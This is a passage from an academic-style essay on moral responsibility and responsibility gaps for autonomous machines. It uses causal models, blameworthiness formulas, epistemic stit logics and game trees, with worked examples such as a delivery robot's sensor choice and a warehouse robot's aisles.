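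If the person has no influence, they cannot have caused a collision and cannot be accountable for one. Kacianka and Pretschner find this design attractive because it makes clear who is accountable. They add that the other two might appeal to manufacturers in practice, because with a human in the loop the machine can make wrong decisions without the manufacturer being clearly accountable. But the design that makes blame easiest to assign also leaves the person on board unable to prevent an accident. A causal diagram can therefore be clear enough to help an investigator without the person having any control.

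### When a choice counts as a cause

The arrows in a model show what *could* influence an outcome. Responsibility for a particular harm requires more. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, sets three conditions for an agent to be responsible for an outcome of an action:

- control: the agent had control over the action;
- causation: the action caused the outcome;
- belief (the "epistemic condition"): the agent believed they could have avoided responsibility by acting differently.

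Beckers assumes that the control condition is always met. He wrote the definition for AI systems, and he treats anything a correctly running program does as under its control. The assumption is reasonable for software but not for people, because many hard cases, such as the dairy operator's, depend on whether the person could have acted differently. Anyone who applies the definition to designers or operators has to establish their control separately.

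The simplest test of causation is whether the harm would have happened without the action. This test fails when two causes are each sufficient for the harm. If two suppliers deliver faulty brake parts, and either fault alone would disable the brakes, removing only one fault would not prevent the failure, so neither counts as a cause under this test. The NESS test from legal theory ("necessary element of a sufficient set") avoids this problem. It defines an event as a cause if it belongs to a set of actual events that guarantees the outcome but would not guarantee it without that event. Each fault passes this test. An event can also cause an outcome through a chain in which each event passes the test as a cause of the next.

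However, chains can give absurd results. In one of Beckers's examples, two assassins aim at the same victim. If the faster one shoots, the victim collapses and the slower one's bullet misses. But the faster one holds fire, and the slower one kills the victim. The NESS test counts holding fire as a cause of the death because it left the victim standing in the way of the slower assassin's bullet. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) therefore adds the condition that the alternative action must not lead to the same outcome by the same route or part of it. Shooting would have killed the victim by part of that route, so holding fire was not a cause.

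The better-known definition by Halpern and Pearl tests whether the outcome would change if one altered the suspected cause while holding certain other facts fixed. It can attribute an outcome to people whose work played no part in it. Beckers adapts an example about loaded guns from Halpern and Pearl, and the example carries over to software. One team writes a faulty lane-changing feature, which would cause a crash if the driver switched it on. The driver leaves it off, so the car runs an older program, whose own fault causes a crash. There would have been no crash if the feature had been sound *and* the driver had switched it on. Halpern and Pearl's definition therefore makes the team's fault part of a cause even though the team's code never ran, whereas Beckers's definition does not.

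Both versions need equations that always give the same result for the same inputs. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) has since proposed a definition that allows for chance and reaches almost identical verdicts. That should help with machines whose behaviour is partly random.

### Beliefs as probabilities

Beckers describes an agent's beliefs before acting by an *epistemic state*. This is a set of situations the agent considers possible, each with a causal model of how things work there, and a probability for each. The belief condition is met if there was an alternative action that, according to these probabilities,

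1. would have made the outcome less likely; or
2. would have left it equally likely but made the agent less likely to cause it.

The second clause covers cases like a firing squad whose members all know that the others will shoot. Each member can avoid causing the death but cannot make it less likely, so without this clause nobody would be responsible.

Beckers gives the outcome priority over the agent's own part in it. To show why, he describes someone who expects an accomplice, with a probability of 0.6, to flip a switch that sets off a bomb. If this person flips a second switch, the explosion is certain, but they will have caused it only if the accomplice does nothing, which has a probability of 0.4. If they leave the second switch alone, the wiring gives them a 0.6 chance of causing the explosion. Someone who cared only about not being the cause would therefore flip the second switch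 and guarantee the explosion. A carmaker could similarly try to avoid being the cause of crashes by having its software hand control to the driver whenever a crash looked likely. If this made crashes more frequent, the carmaker would still meet clause 1.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, measure a degree instead. Compared with an alternative a′, the blameworthiness of an action a for a harm h is

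[P(h if a) − P(h if a′)] × [N − extra cost of a′] / N,

where a negative difference in probability counts as 0, and so does a negative extra cost. The agent's degree is the highest value over all alternatives. The cost factor excuses Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. N has to be larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less the cost excuses. This measure does not depend on who caused the harm, which makes it close to a graded version of Beckers's first clause.

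### The designer who did not read the logs

These parts can be combined into a definition of foreseeability for designers. Let P* stand for the probabilities that the designer *ought* to have had when choosing a design d. A harm h was foreseeable for that designer if there was an available design d′ such that

P*(h if d) > P*(h if d′),

or such that the two were equal and d was more likely to cause h. The difference between the two probabilities measures how much avoidable risk the designer could have foreseen.

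The designer of the delivery robot believed the supplier's claim that the new sensor would miss a person behind the robot 0.1% of the time. The established sensor was known to miss 1% of the time. But the company's own test logs recorded ten misses in 200 trials with the new sensor, or 5%.

| Probabilities used | New sensor misses | Established sensor misses | Avoidable risk | Belief condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
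| The designer's actual beliefs | 0.1% | 1% | 0 | Not met |
| The beliefs the logs support | 5% | 1% | 4 percentage points | Met |

The designer believed they had chosen the safer sensor, but the logs showed that it was five times as likely to fail as the other. Beckers's definition uses the agent's own beliefs, and by those beliefs choosing the other sensor could not have reduced the risk. This designer would therefore not be responsible under that definition. The tracing condition requires only that someone be "in a position to understand" the machine, and P* specifies what that means. The designer was in that position because the logs were on their own server.

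*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) makes the same distinction with a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's blame for a patient's death is 0 relative to what the doctor believed, but high relative to what the doctor would have believed after reading the medical literature. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner likewise think a doctor too lazy to read the warnings should be judged by the probabilities the doctor should have had.

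The beliefs a designer is expected to have can be derived from the designer's own beliefs and the available evidence, without relying on anyone else's opinions. Suppose the designer was 99% sure that low sun does not affect the new sensor and that its miss rate is therefore 0.05%, but thought there was a 1% chance that low sun does affect it and that the rate is 5%. Together these give the designer's overall estimate of 0.1%. Ten misses in 200 trials are far more likely if the sun does affect the sensor, so a designer with these beliefs who then read the logs would have become almost certain that the miss rate was 5%.

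It is harder to say which evidence a designer ought to have had. Designers might be expected to read their own project's logs, but perhaps not another department's. If nobody ran a relevant test, there are no logs, and P* has to reflect what the test would have shown. Leaving such cases out would reward companies for not testing. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that in product liability law, manufacturers' internal risk assessments routinely serve as evidence of hazards they knew or could have known about. A company that avoids writing such assessments would at least make the case against it harder to prove.

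Ordinary people seem to judge a developer who knowingly releases a dangerous AI system much like one who never tests it. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked 159 people about an AI system that hacked bank accounts. Some read that the developer had discovered this ability in tests and released the system anyway, and others read that the developer had skipped the tests. The two groups' ratings of how much the developer caused the harm and deserved blame did not differ significantly. This is suggestive at best, because the user's request also differed. The user ordered the hacking in the first story but only asked the system to make money in the second.

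A company could settle much of this before release by listing the tests and reports that each role requires. An auditor could then check whether the designer had read them, and recalculate the risk from those documents.

### Costs and descriptions

The cost factor in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's formula partly excuses the designer. If the established sensor would have cost an extra €300,000, the designer's degree falls from 0.04 to 0.028 when N is €1 million, but only to 0.039 when N is €10 million. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that the size of the reduction is somewhat subjective, and a manufacturer and an injured pedestrian would surely choose different values of N.

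How the harm is described matters much more. Suppose people stand behind the company's robots on 1,000 occasions. The new sensor will miss them about 50 times and the established one about 10 times.

| Description of the harm | Probability with new sensor | Probability with established sensor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot misses a person on one particular occasion | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
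| Robots miss at least one person in 1,000 occasions | Almost 1 | 0.99996 | 0.00004 |
| Robots miss more than 30 people in 1,000 occasions | Over 0.99 | Almost 0 | Over 0.99 |

This bears on the dispute between Vargas and his critics about how specific a foreseen outcome has to be. *Acting with AI* (2026) reports that some legal scholars want courts to assess foreseeability at a general level, because AI failures are foreseeable as a class even if individual failures are not. However, a broader description does not always make it easier to hold the designer responsible. "A robot will miss someone at some point" was the easiest of the three outcomes to foresee, but the choice of sensor barely affected it. For a product sold in large numbers, the most informative description of the outcome is usually the number of failures.

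Beckers's causal condition still applies to each accident separately. If the established sensor would also have missed the person, the choice of sensor did not cause that accident, however bad the logs were.

### Expected knowledge in an X-ray experiment

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also judge agents by the knowledge they should have. In their experiment, a weak neural network checks chest X-rays for pneumonia. If it is confident, it classifies the image itself. Otherwise it flags the image for a doctor, who is simulated by a stronger network. Qi and colleagues call an error *avoidable* if the doctor alone would have classified the image correctly, and *inevitable* otherwise.

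| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism |
| Inevitable, not flagged | 83 | The AI and the designer of the flagging mechanism |
| Inevitable, flagged | 2 | The doctor |

Flagging the images behind the 83 errors would have changed nothing, since the doctor would have got them wrong too. Qi and colleagues still hold the designer responsible, on the grounds that an AI system should always consider that asking a human might help. Under Beckers's definition, the designer would probably not be responsible for these errors. In the simplest model, flagging would have led to the same wrong diagnosis by the same route, so the failure to flag was not a cause. One could still criticise the designer for taking a risk.

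Qi and colleagues describe the expected knowledge in words but give it no probability. Their rule assigns the designer a share in 156 of the 158 errors, whether or not the designer could have foreseen them. One could test foreseeability by treating the confidence level at which the network stops flagging as the design choice, and using the validation data available before release to estimate how many errors a stricter level would have prevented. No later paper seems to have done this.

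### Who chooses the variables

Chockler and Halpern observe that the equations of a causal model are typically obvious once the variables are chosen, but the choice of variables may not be. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits it first. Both children are causes in a model with variables only for the two throws and the bottle, but only Suzy is a cause if the model also has variables for which rock hits the bottle. Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020), in *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, warn that modelling is "highly subjective and context sensitive" and that any conclusion holds only relative to the model.

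Only variables with an equation in the model can be causes, so each side in a dispute has an interest in choosing which variables those are. If the manufacturer's expert treats the sensor as a background condition, which has no equation, only the operator can have caused the accident in that model. The operator's lawyer might add a variable for the number of robots the operator had to watch, which the employer set at twenty. If the operator would have noticed the danger with only five robots, the employer's decision was a cause too.

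No list of variables is neutral, but some are better than others. A regulator could require the model to include a variable for every decision about the machine, its users or their working conditions that could have affected the harm. Manufacturers could submit this model before release, when nobody yet knows who will be blamed because of it.

### Harms outside the designer's model

The calculation with the logs worked because the designer had given a 1% probability to the sun affecting the sensor. A designer who had never thought of the sun would have given it a probability of zero, which no number of failed trials can raise under the usual rules for updating probabilities. That designer might conclude that the sensor was faulty in some unknown way, but only if their model included unknown faults.

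Like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Beckers assumes, for simplicity, that all the models an agent considers have the same variables. Their accounts therefore cannot directly represent a designer whose models lack a variable that other people's models include. The investigator has to add the variable when constructing P*, and thereby decides that the designer ought to have thought of it. That decision is easy to defend if other companies had reported problems with low sun, if a safety standard mentioned them, or if a car's designers forgot that some pedestrians use wheelchairs.

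If nobody in the field could have thought of the hazard, P* gives it no probability either, and the harm was not foreseeable under that description. But designers can foresee that they will overlook something. If 6 of a company's last 40 field failures came from causes missing from its hazard lists, its next list should include "something else", with a probability that reflects that share. The designer could then compare designs by how safely they fail, for instance by whether the robot stops when its sensors give conflicting readings.

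### Changes after release

Kacianka and Pretschner assume that a good model for predicting a system's behaviour is also a good model for explaining an accident afterwards. This assumption fails if the equations change between the prediction and the accident, through wear, an update or learning. Suppose tests before release had found that the new sensor had a miss rate of only 0.5%, so that choosing it over the established sensor would have been right. A year later, dust has raised the miss rate to 5%, and reports from the street show the increase.

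The designer's original choice still passes, because P* refers to the time of that choice. But leaving the robots on the street is a new choice with a new P*, and replacing the sensors is an alternative that would reduce the risk by 4 percentage points. From then on, harm is foreseeable for whoever receives the reports and can order a recall. If the company collects no reports, foreseeability again depends on what it ought to have known.

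Letting a system learn during use is a design choice. Beckers's epistemic state can in principle cover this choice, because it assigns probabilities to causal models, including models of what the system might become. Estimating these probabilities is much harder than counting missed pedestrians. Qi and colleagues leave sequences of decisions to future research.

### Designers who each foresee a part

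Most machines have many designers, and a designer's blameworthiness can depend on what they believe about the others. In the earlier example of two suppliers of faulty brake parts, the first thinks there is a 10% chance that the other's part is faulty, and the second thinks there is a 95% chance. By their own estimates, delivering a faulty part raises the probability of brake failure from 0.10 to 1 for the first and from 0.95 to 1 for the second. Leaving costs aside, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's degree of blameworthiness is 0.90 for the first supplier and only 0.05 for the second, even though the second thought the brakes would probably fail anyway.

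Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find a similar result "somewhat disconcerting". When fishermen each expect the others to overfish, each has a low degree of blameworthiness, although as a group they could have saved the stock and have a degree close to 1. Beckers's measure reduces this effect by adding α times the difference in the probability of causing the harm. The suppliers' degrees become 0.90 + α and 0.05 + α, but he does not give a value for α.

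Chockler and Halpern use a different rule: an agent's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. Each supplier gets ½. If eleven reviewers unanimously approve a dangerous design that needed six votes, each gets 1/6, because five others would have had to vote differently. A company could therefore dilute everyone's responsibility by adding reviewers, which is a good reason not to use this rule alone.

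None of these measures helps when each team knows only half of the danger. Suppose the robot's sensor team knows that the new sensor misses 5%, all in low sun, but is 98% sure that the planning software refuses to reverse in low sun, so it puts the risk at 0.1% (2% of 5%). The planning team has removed that rule because it trusts the supplier's claim that the sensor misses only 0.1%. Both teams believe the risk is 0.1%, but it is 5%. As *Acting with AI* argues, foreseeability at a general level can establish that somebody had a duty of care, but not how to divide the fault between several parties.

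Whether either team ought to have known more depends on whether it had a duty to ask the other. If the company never gave anyone that duty, P* may be 0.1% for both teams, and the harm was foreseeable to the company but to none of its engineers. The company can prevent this by making one engineer responsible for reading both teams' documents. That engineer's P* would be 5%, which is also why the tracing condition requires one person who understands the whole machine.

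## Tracing in logics of knowledge, action and time

The tracing condition requires one person to know two things. Logics of knowledge can distinguish this from two people knowing one thing each, as with the robot company's two teams. Nobody seems to have published a logic that encodes the tracking and tracing conditions by name. But logicians in Utrecht have developed most of the components needed to formalize tracing, so one can reconstruct the condition from them.

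### Two bombs and a broken radio

*Stit Semantics for Epistemic Notions Based on Information Disclosure in Interactive Settings* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2019) explains its logic with a story inspired by a *Mission: Impossible* film. Terrorists have planted two bombs, L and B, each with a red wire, a green wire and a fail-safe. Cutting the red wire disarms a bomb if its fail-safe is on and sets it off if not. The green wire works the other way round. But if neither fail-safe is on, both bombs explode no matter which wires anyone cuts.

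Ethan first tries to switch on the fail-safes. Luther and Benji must then each cut a wire at the same moment, Luther on bomb L and Benji on bomb B. Their radios have failed, so they don't know that Ethan switched on only bomb B's fail-safe. Each cuts red, which is the right wire in two of the three cases they could survive, and bomb L goes off. In a second version, Luther secretly works for the terrorists. He finds out what Ethan did and cuts red so that bomb L will explode.

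Person i knows that φ, written Kᵢφ with the knowledge operator K, if φ is true in every situation that i cannot tell apart from the actual one. The honest Luther cannot tell whether Ethan switched on both fail-safes, one or neither. In some of these situations the red wire disarms bomb L, so he does not know that cutting it will set the bomb off.

Time in this logic is a tree with one past and many possible futures. Each choice keeps some branches open and closes others. *Stit* is short for "sees to it that", and the logic has these operators:

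- [i]φ: person i sees to it that φ, meaning that φ is true on every branch i's choice leaves open, whatever the others do;
- □φ: φ is settled, meaning that it is true on every branch through the present moment;
- ◇φ: φ is true on at least one such branch;
- Xφ and Yφ: φ is true at the next moment, or was true at the last one.

Both Luthers see to it that bomb L goes off, because Benji's choice cannot prevent it. Only the treacherous Luther does so knowingly.

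### Four kinds of knowledge

Ramírez Abarca and Broersen combine these operators to define what people know at different stages of a decision. In the table, "all" stands for everyone acting together.

| Kind of knowledge | Formula | Honest Luther | Treacherous Luther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing: what will be true whatever anyone does now | □Kᵢ□Xφ | Does not know which fail-safes are on | Knows that only B's is on |
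| While choosing: what one's own choice guarantees | Kᵢ[i]Xφ | Does not know that L will go off | Knows that L will go off |
| After the choices: what everyone's choices together brought about | XKᵢY[all]Xφ | Knows that a bomb went off, but not which | Knows that L went off |
| Know-how: knowing that one has an action that would knowingly achieve φ | □Kᵢ◇Kᵢ[i]Xφ | Does not know how to disarm L | Knows how to set off L |

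They prove that whatever people know before choosing, they still know while choosing and afterwards. They conclude that the honest Luther should be excused and the treacherous one held responsible.

Emiliano Lorini and colleagues assumed that people always know which action they are performing. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen reject this assumption because it would rule out ignorance as an excuse for Ethan, who might switch on a fail-safe without knowing which bomb it belongs to. The same applies to a driver who presses a button without realising that the car has changed modes.

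Ethan is like a designer, since he acts first and so determines what the others can achieve. Luther is more like an operator, who needs knowledge before choosing because the designer's decisions are by then settled facts about the machine. The operator also needs know-how, such as how to stop a car that is heading for a motorcyclist.

For a designer, the most relevant kinds are knowledge while choosing, which concerns what this design guarantees, and know-how, which concerns whether the designer could knowingly have produced a safer one. Knowledge after the choices comes too late for the decision that caused an accident, but a designer who reads the accident reports has it before choosing whether to recall the machine. Investigators also need this later knowledge, and they may never get it. Even afterwards, Benji doesn't learn that Luther set off bomb L.

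### A logic of responsibility

*A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) adds intentions and obligations. It distinguishes causal responsibility (the person brought φ about), informational responsibility (they did so knowingly) and motivational responsibility (they also intended it). Each has an active form for contributions and a passive form for omissions. This logic leaves out the operators for time.

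| Responsibility of person i for φ | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | [i]φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ | φ ∧ ◇[i]¬φ |
| Informational | Kᵢ[i]φ ∧ ◇Kᵢ[i]¬φ | φ ∧ Kᵢ¬[i]¬φ ∧ ◇Kᵢ[i]¬φ |
| Motivational | The same, and i intended to bring φ about | The same, and i intended not to prevent φ |

The honest Luther is only causally responsible for bomb L going off, while the treacherous Luther bears all three kinds of responsibility because he could knowingly have disarmed it with the green wire.

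How much blame someone deserves also depends on what they ought to have done. They *objectively* ought to do what is best given the facts, and *subjectively* what is best given what they know. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, illustrate this with a hidden coin. A player gets €10 for guessing correctly or for declining to guess, and nothing for guessing wrong. A player who cannot see the coin subjectively ought to decline, although guessing correctly would be just as good. Both Luthers objectively ought to cut the green wire, but only the treacherous one subjectively ought to. Ramírez Abarca ranks blame highest when someone violates both obligations.

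Every formula in the table requires that i could have *guaranteed* that φ did not happen. Ramírez Abarca acknowledges that this makes the logic lenient towards blameworthy people. For example, the treacherous Luther is responsible for bomb L going off but not for there being an explosion, because Benji might have cut the wrong wire on bomb B. Nor could any designer be responsible for a collision if every available sensor sometimes misses people. The probabilities in the previous section handle such cases better. The logic works for designers if φ describes the machine rather than the accident. For instance, the designer did guarantee that "the robot goes into service with a sensor that low sun can blind", and could have guaranteed the opposite.

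Ramírez Abarca proved that the logic is sound, meaning that its axioms and rules prove only formulas that are true in all its models. It is an open problem whether the logic is also complete, meaning that the axioms and rules prove all such formulas. But he proved completeness for a variant that assigns outcomes separate values for objective and subjective obligations and drops the axiom that the two never conflict. He left for future work group knowledge, time, and how hard it is for a computer to check the formulas. His doctoral thesis, *Logics of Responsibility* (2023), develops the theory more fully.

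### Grades of guilty mind

Criminal lawyers have long distinguished degrees of knowledge. Broersen (2009), in *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'*, starts from the five grades of guilty mind in American law:

- purposely: the person aims at the result;
- knowingly: they are certain that their conduct will lead to it;
- recklessly: they are aware of the circumstances and do what a law-abiding person would not;
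- negligently: they are unaware, but a reasonable person would have been aware;
- strict liability: their state of mind is irrelevant.

Broersen formalises all but the first, which would need an account of intentions. Each grade corresponds to violating a different type of obligation, and the stronger the obligation, the fewer excuses it allows. "I didn't know what I was doing" excuses a violation of an obligation not to cause harm knowingly, but not a violation of one that covers negligence.

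A person who "understands" a machine's effects and uses it anyway acts knowingly or recklessly, while one who was only "in a position to understand" them is at most negligent. The tracing condition covers both cases equally because it concerns whether anyone can answer for the machine, not how severely to judge that person.

### Who has to know what

To encode tracing, let c be a statement of the machine's capabilities and possible effects, such as "this weapon mistakes farmers carrying tools for fighters". Let aᵢ be the statement that others may legitimately blame person i for what the weapon does. The condition could then mean at least three things:

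- **One person knows both:** for some person i, Kᵢc ∧ Kᵢaᵢ.
- **Different people may know each part:** for some i and j, Kᵢc ∧ Kⱼaⱼ.
- **The group would know both if it pooled its knowledge:** for some j, D(c ∧ aⱼ).

The operator D stands for distributed knowledge. Dφ is true if φ holds in every situation that nobody in the group can rule out.

Three situations are enough to model the case in which the programmers knew the weapon's limits and the commanders knew they were answerable. For simplicity, the model has one programmer and one commander.

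| Situation | The weapon has the flaw (c) | The programmer is answerable | The commander is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (actual) | True | True | True |
| 2 | True | False | True |
| 3 | False | True | True |

The programmer cannot tell situation 1 from situation 2, and the commander cannot tell situation 1 from situation 3. The programmer therefore knows only about the flaw, and the commander knows only about being answerable. The case fails the one-person formula because neither of them knows both. It satisfies the other two because they know each part between them, and if they pooled their knowledge only situation 1 would remain, so the group would know both.

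The robot company's teams satisfy only the pooled formula. Each team knew only half of the danger, so nobody knew c, even if both teams knew they were answerable.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven first refer to understanding by "one or more relevant human persons", and this wording fits several of these formulas. They then specify that at least one person must meet both clauses, and later add that this person must do so "at the same time". Summaries of the condition are often less precise.

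| Wording | Most literal formula | Verdict on the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues: moral and technical understanding by at least one relevant person | Kᵢc ∧ Kᵢaᵢ | Gap |
| *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026): the understanding of "some relevant humans" | Kᵢc ∧ Kⱼaⱼ, or the one-person formula | Unclear |
| Baum and colleagues: someone who understands the capabilities and is appropriately positioned for responsibility | Kᵢc ∧ aᵢ | No gap |
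| George and colleagues: one can trace responsibility to at least one person | aᵢ | No gap |

These summaries are brief, and the stricter condition may well be intended. But an engineer who built a checklist from the last two would approve the weapon, because the programmer is answerable but doesn't know it. Another easy mistake is to require only that one person knows c and knows that *somebody* is answerable. The programmer passes that test because the programmer thinks of the commander as answerable.

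Pooled knowledge prevents no harm until people share it. This weakens one defence of the pooled formula, that no single person can understand every part of a modern machine. The formula is more useful for diagnosis. If it holds and the one-person formula fails, people can solve the problem by telling each other what they know. Once the programmer tells the commander about the flaw, for example, the commander can rule out situation 3 and knows both parts. If both formulas fail, someone has to run more tests.

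Requiring *everyone* in the group to know c would be excessive, because a pilot has to rely on mechanics to know things that the pilot does not. Logics of group knowledge also have an operator for this stronger requirement, as *Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains.

### Knowledge at the earlier choice

Tracing usually looks back from a harm to an earlier decision. Let r be a risky state of affairs that person i could have prevented, such as the weapon going into service with its flaw. Responsibility traces back to i if, at some earlier moment,

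Kᵢ(c ∧ aᵢ) ∧ Xr ∧ ◇Kᵢ[i]X¬r,

and r later led to the harm. At that moment, i knew what the machine could do and that they were answerable, r was about to come about, and i could knowingly have prevented it. For Dan, the drunk driver, r is his being drunk at the wheel. The formula is true when he starts drinking, although by the time of the accident he has lost control. If someone drugs his tea without his knowledge, it is true of him at no moment. The formula does not say that r caused the harm, so a causal model has to establish that separately.

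Adding time raises the question of whether a person must satisfy both clauses at once. Suppose an engineer fully understands a car's software in January but thinks that its safety is another department's responsibility. In March the company retrains the software. In June the engineer becomes head of safety and learns that they will have to answer for the car. The engineer has satisfied both clauses, but never at the same time and about the same software. The statement c has to describe the version in use, and the engineer must know it when deciding whether to keep the car on the road.

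Ramírez Abarca and Broersen also assume that people never forget. In their logic, someone who knew a fact at one moment knows at the next moment that it was true. This assumption is harmless when judging a past choice, but an auditor cannot rely on it to determine whether anybody understands a ten-year-old machine today.

A company could make somebody responsible for staying informed about a machine until the company withdraws it. *A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) presents a logic that can express such lasting duties with an "until" operator, for example a borrower's duty to pay interest every year until the loan is repaid. The logic is complete, and a computer can in principle decide whether any formula in it is valid. It can express an engineer's duty to read every incident report until the machine is withdrawn, but it has no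 knowledge operator, so it cannot express that the engineer understands the reports.

### Being in a position to understand

Both clauses accept people who do not understand but are "in a position to". A natural first attempt is to say that i has some action that would guarantee that they know c at the next moment:

◇[i]XKᵢc.

Requiring only that an engineer have some action that would reveal a flaw is too weak. If one of 10,000 files on a server describes a sensor fault, an engineer who has never heard of the file still has such an action, namely opening it. Adding a know-how requirement, so that the engineer must also know which action to take, doesn't solve the problem. An engineer who knows that opening a particular file will lead them to know that the sensor is faulty already knows that it is faulty.

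The solution is to replace "knows that c" with "knows whether c":

□Kᵢ◇Kᵢ[i]X(Kᵢc ∨ Kᵢ¬c).

This means that i knows how to find out whether c is true. The designer of the delivery robot met this condition if they knew that the test logs would show whether low sun blinds the new sensor, even though they had not read them. An engineer with 10,000 unlabelled files does not meet it. A company can check this condition more easily than it can check understanding, by asking engineers where they would look.

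The verdict on the weapon now depends on which clause uses this weaker formula. If clause (b) uses it, the problem from the first section returns, because a programmer satisfies the condition by knowing that they could ask a lawyer whether they are answerable. If clause (a) uses it, the commander satisfies the condition as long as they knew of a training course that would have explained the weapon's limits. The wording of clause (a) allows the weaker formula, so Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can find a gap only if they also assume that the commander had no such way to learn about the weapon.

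### Ideal knowers

In these logics, people implausibly know every truth of logic and everything that follows from the facts they know. Anyone who knew a car's complete source code would therefore know how the car behaves in every situation the code covers. In an earlier example, a solver had to search for the distance of 12.01 m at which a car failed to brake, but someone who reasoned this perfectly would have known it from reading the code. Likewise, an engineer who knew all the numbers in a neural network would know everything it could do. A manufacturer could then formally satisfy clause (a) by giving one employee the files.

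Assessors can avoid this by counting only what people can show they know. They would list statements about the machine, such as "it does not brake for stationary lorries", and test whether each person can say which are true. Kᵢc would then stand for a test result, and nobody would get credit for consequences they had not worked out.

Ideal knowers also know when they don't know something. In the model, the commander knows that they don't know whether the weapon has the flaw, so they have good reason to ask. The commander in the original case overestimates the weapon and sees no reason to ask. Representing such confident mistakes requires a separate operator for belief. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) adds one using probabilities.

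Answerability raises a different problem because the formulas represent it as a bare proposition, aᵢ. The logic therefore treats knowing that one is answerable the same way as knowing the weapon's weight. Someone who could say that others would blame them, but saw no reason to care, would satisfy clause (b). The logic also does not explain what makes the blame legitimate.

One could try to give aᵢ more content by defining it through the obligations in Ramírez Abarca's logic, so that the programmer is answerable if they ought to have prevented the weapon's use near farms. But one of his axioms implies that people always know their subjective obligations. If being answerable meant having a subjective obligation, the programmer would have to know about it, and the split case could not arise. Objective obligations avoid this problem because people can be ignorant of them, but in this logic they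 are ignorant only when they do not know some fact about the world, such as which fail-safe is on. The programmer knows the facts about the weapon but is mistaken about whose job it is to act on them.

Broersen separates ignorance of the act ("I did not know what I was doing"), which roughly corresponds to clause (a), from ignorance of the obligation ("I did not know I had to"), which roughly corresponds to clause (b). Criminal law traditionally rejects the second excuse, so a court that treated the programmer's mistake as ignorance of the law would hold the programmer responsible, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find that nobody satisfies the tracing condition.

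## Checking a design for responsibility gaps in advance

The formulas for tracing describe what people knew. Researchers have also studied what people could have prevented, which can be analysed before anyone uses the machine. Given the order in which people and machines make their decisions, the analysis checks whether any sequence of decisions could end in a harm that nobody was able to prevent.

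### Two aisles and three decisions

In this invented example, a warehouse robot with a heavy load has to drive down the left or the right aisle, and people are working in both. The supervisor first decides whether to clear the right aisle. The robot then picks an aisle, and the operator, having seen where it is going, decides whether to clear the left one. The robot hits someone whenever it enters an aisle that nobody has cleared.

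A *game tree* shows every way a situation can turn out. Each branching point is a decision by one agent (a person or a machine), each branch is an option, and each endpoint is an outcome. An agent is *counterfactually responsible* for a harm if, at some point on the path to it, the agent had a strategy that would have avoided the harm whatever the others did.

To find these points, one works backwards from the outcomes. An agent can guarantee safety at a point where they choose the branch if at least one branch leads to a point where they can still guarantee it, and at a point where someone else chooses if every branch does.

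| Supervisor | Robot | Operator | Result | Who could have guaranteed safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not clear right | Goes right | No influence | Collision | **Nobody** |
| Does not clear right | Goes left | Does not clear left | Collision | Operator |
| Does not clear right | Goes left | Clears left | Safe | |
| Clears right | Goes right | No influence | Safe | |
| Clears right | Goes left | Does not clear left | Collision | Operator and robot |
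| Clears right | Goes left | Clears left | Safe | |

The collision in the right aisle is a responsibility gap. The supervisor could have cleared that aisle, but the robot might then have gone left and the operator might have done nothing. The robot could have gone left, but that would have been safe only with the operator's help. The operator had no influence over the right aisle.

Now suppose the robot announces its aisle first and waits. If it announces the right aisle, the supervisor can guarantee safety by clearing that aisle, and if it announces the left, the operator can do the same. Every collision now has exactly one responsible agent, a person, although nobody has gained any new powers.

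Another repair keeps the original order but programs the robot to always take the right aisle if it is clear. The supervisor can then guarantee safety from the start and is responsible for every collision.

### A prisoner in Montana

*Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (Shi, 2023) develops a logic for such trees. Its main example is Barry Beach, whom a Montana court sentenced in 1984 to 100 years in prison for murder. Under the state's procedure, the Governor could grant clemency only if a board first recommended it. If the board refuses, nobody is counterfactually responsible for Beach staying in prison, because the board could not have guaranteed his release without the Governor, and the Governor never gets to decide.

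*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) uses a death-row version of this case to show that changing who decides first does not always help. Both parties have to agree, so whichever goes first can refuse and leave the other unable to change the outcome.

It seems odd that the board bears no responsibility for a result it brought about. Shi therefore adds responsibility for *seeing to it*, an idea adapted from stit logic. Agents have this responsibility if they could guarantee the result from the start, kept that ability throughout, and made the move that removed the last chance of any other result. The board meets all three requirements when it refuses.

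Shi proves that in any tree with two agents, the two forms of responsibility together leave no gap, unless the result was inevitable. The proof is less reassuring when the agents are a person and a machine, because the responsible agent may be the machine.

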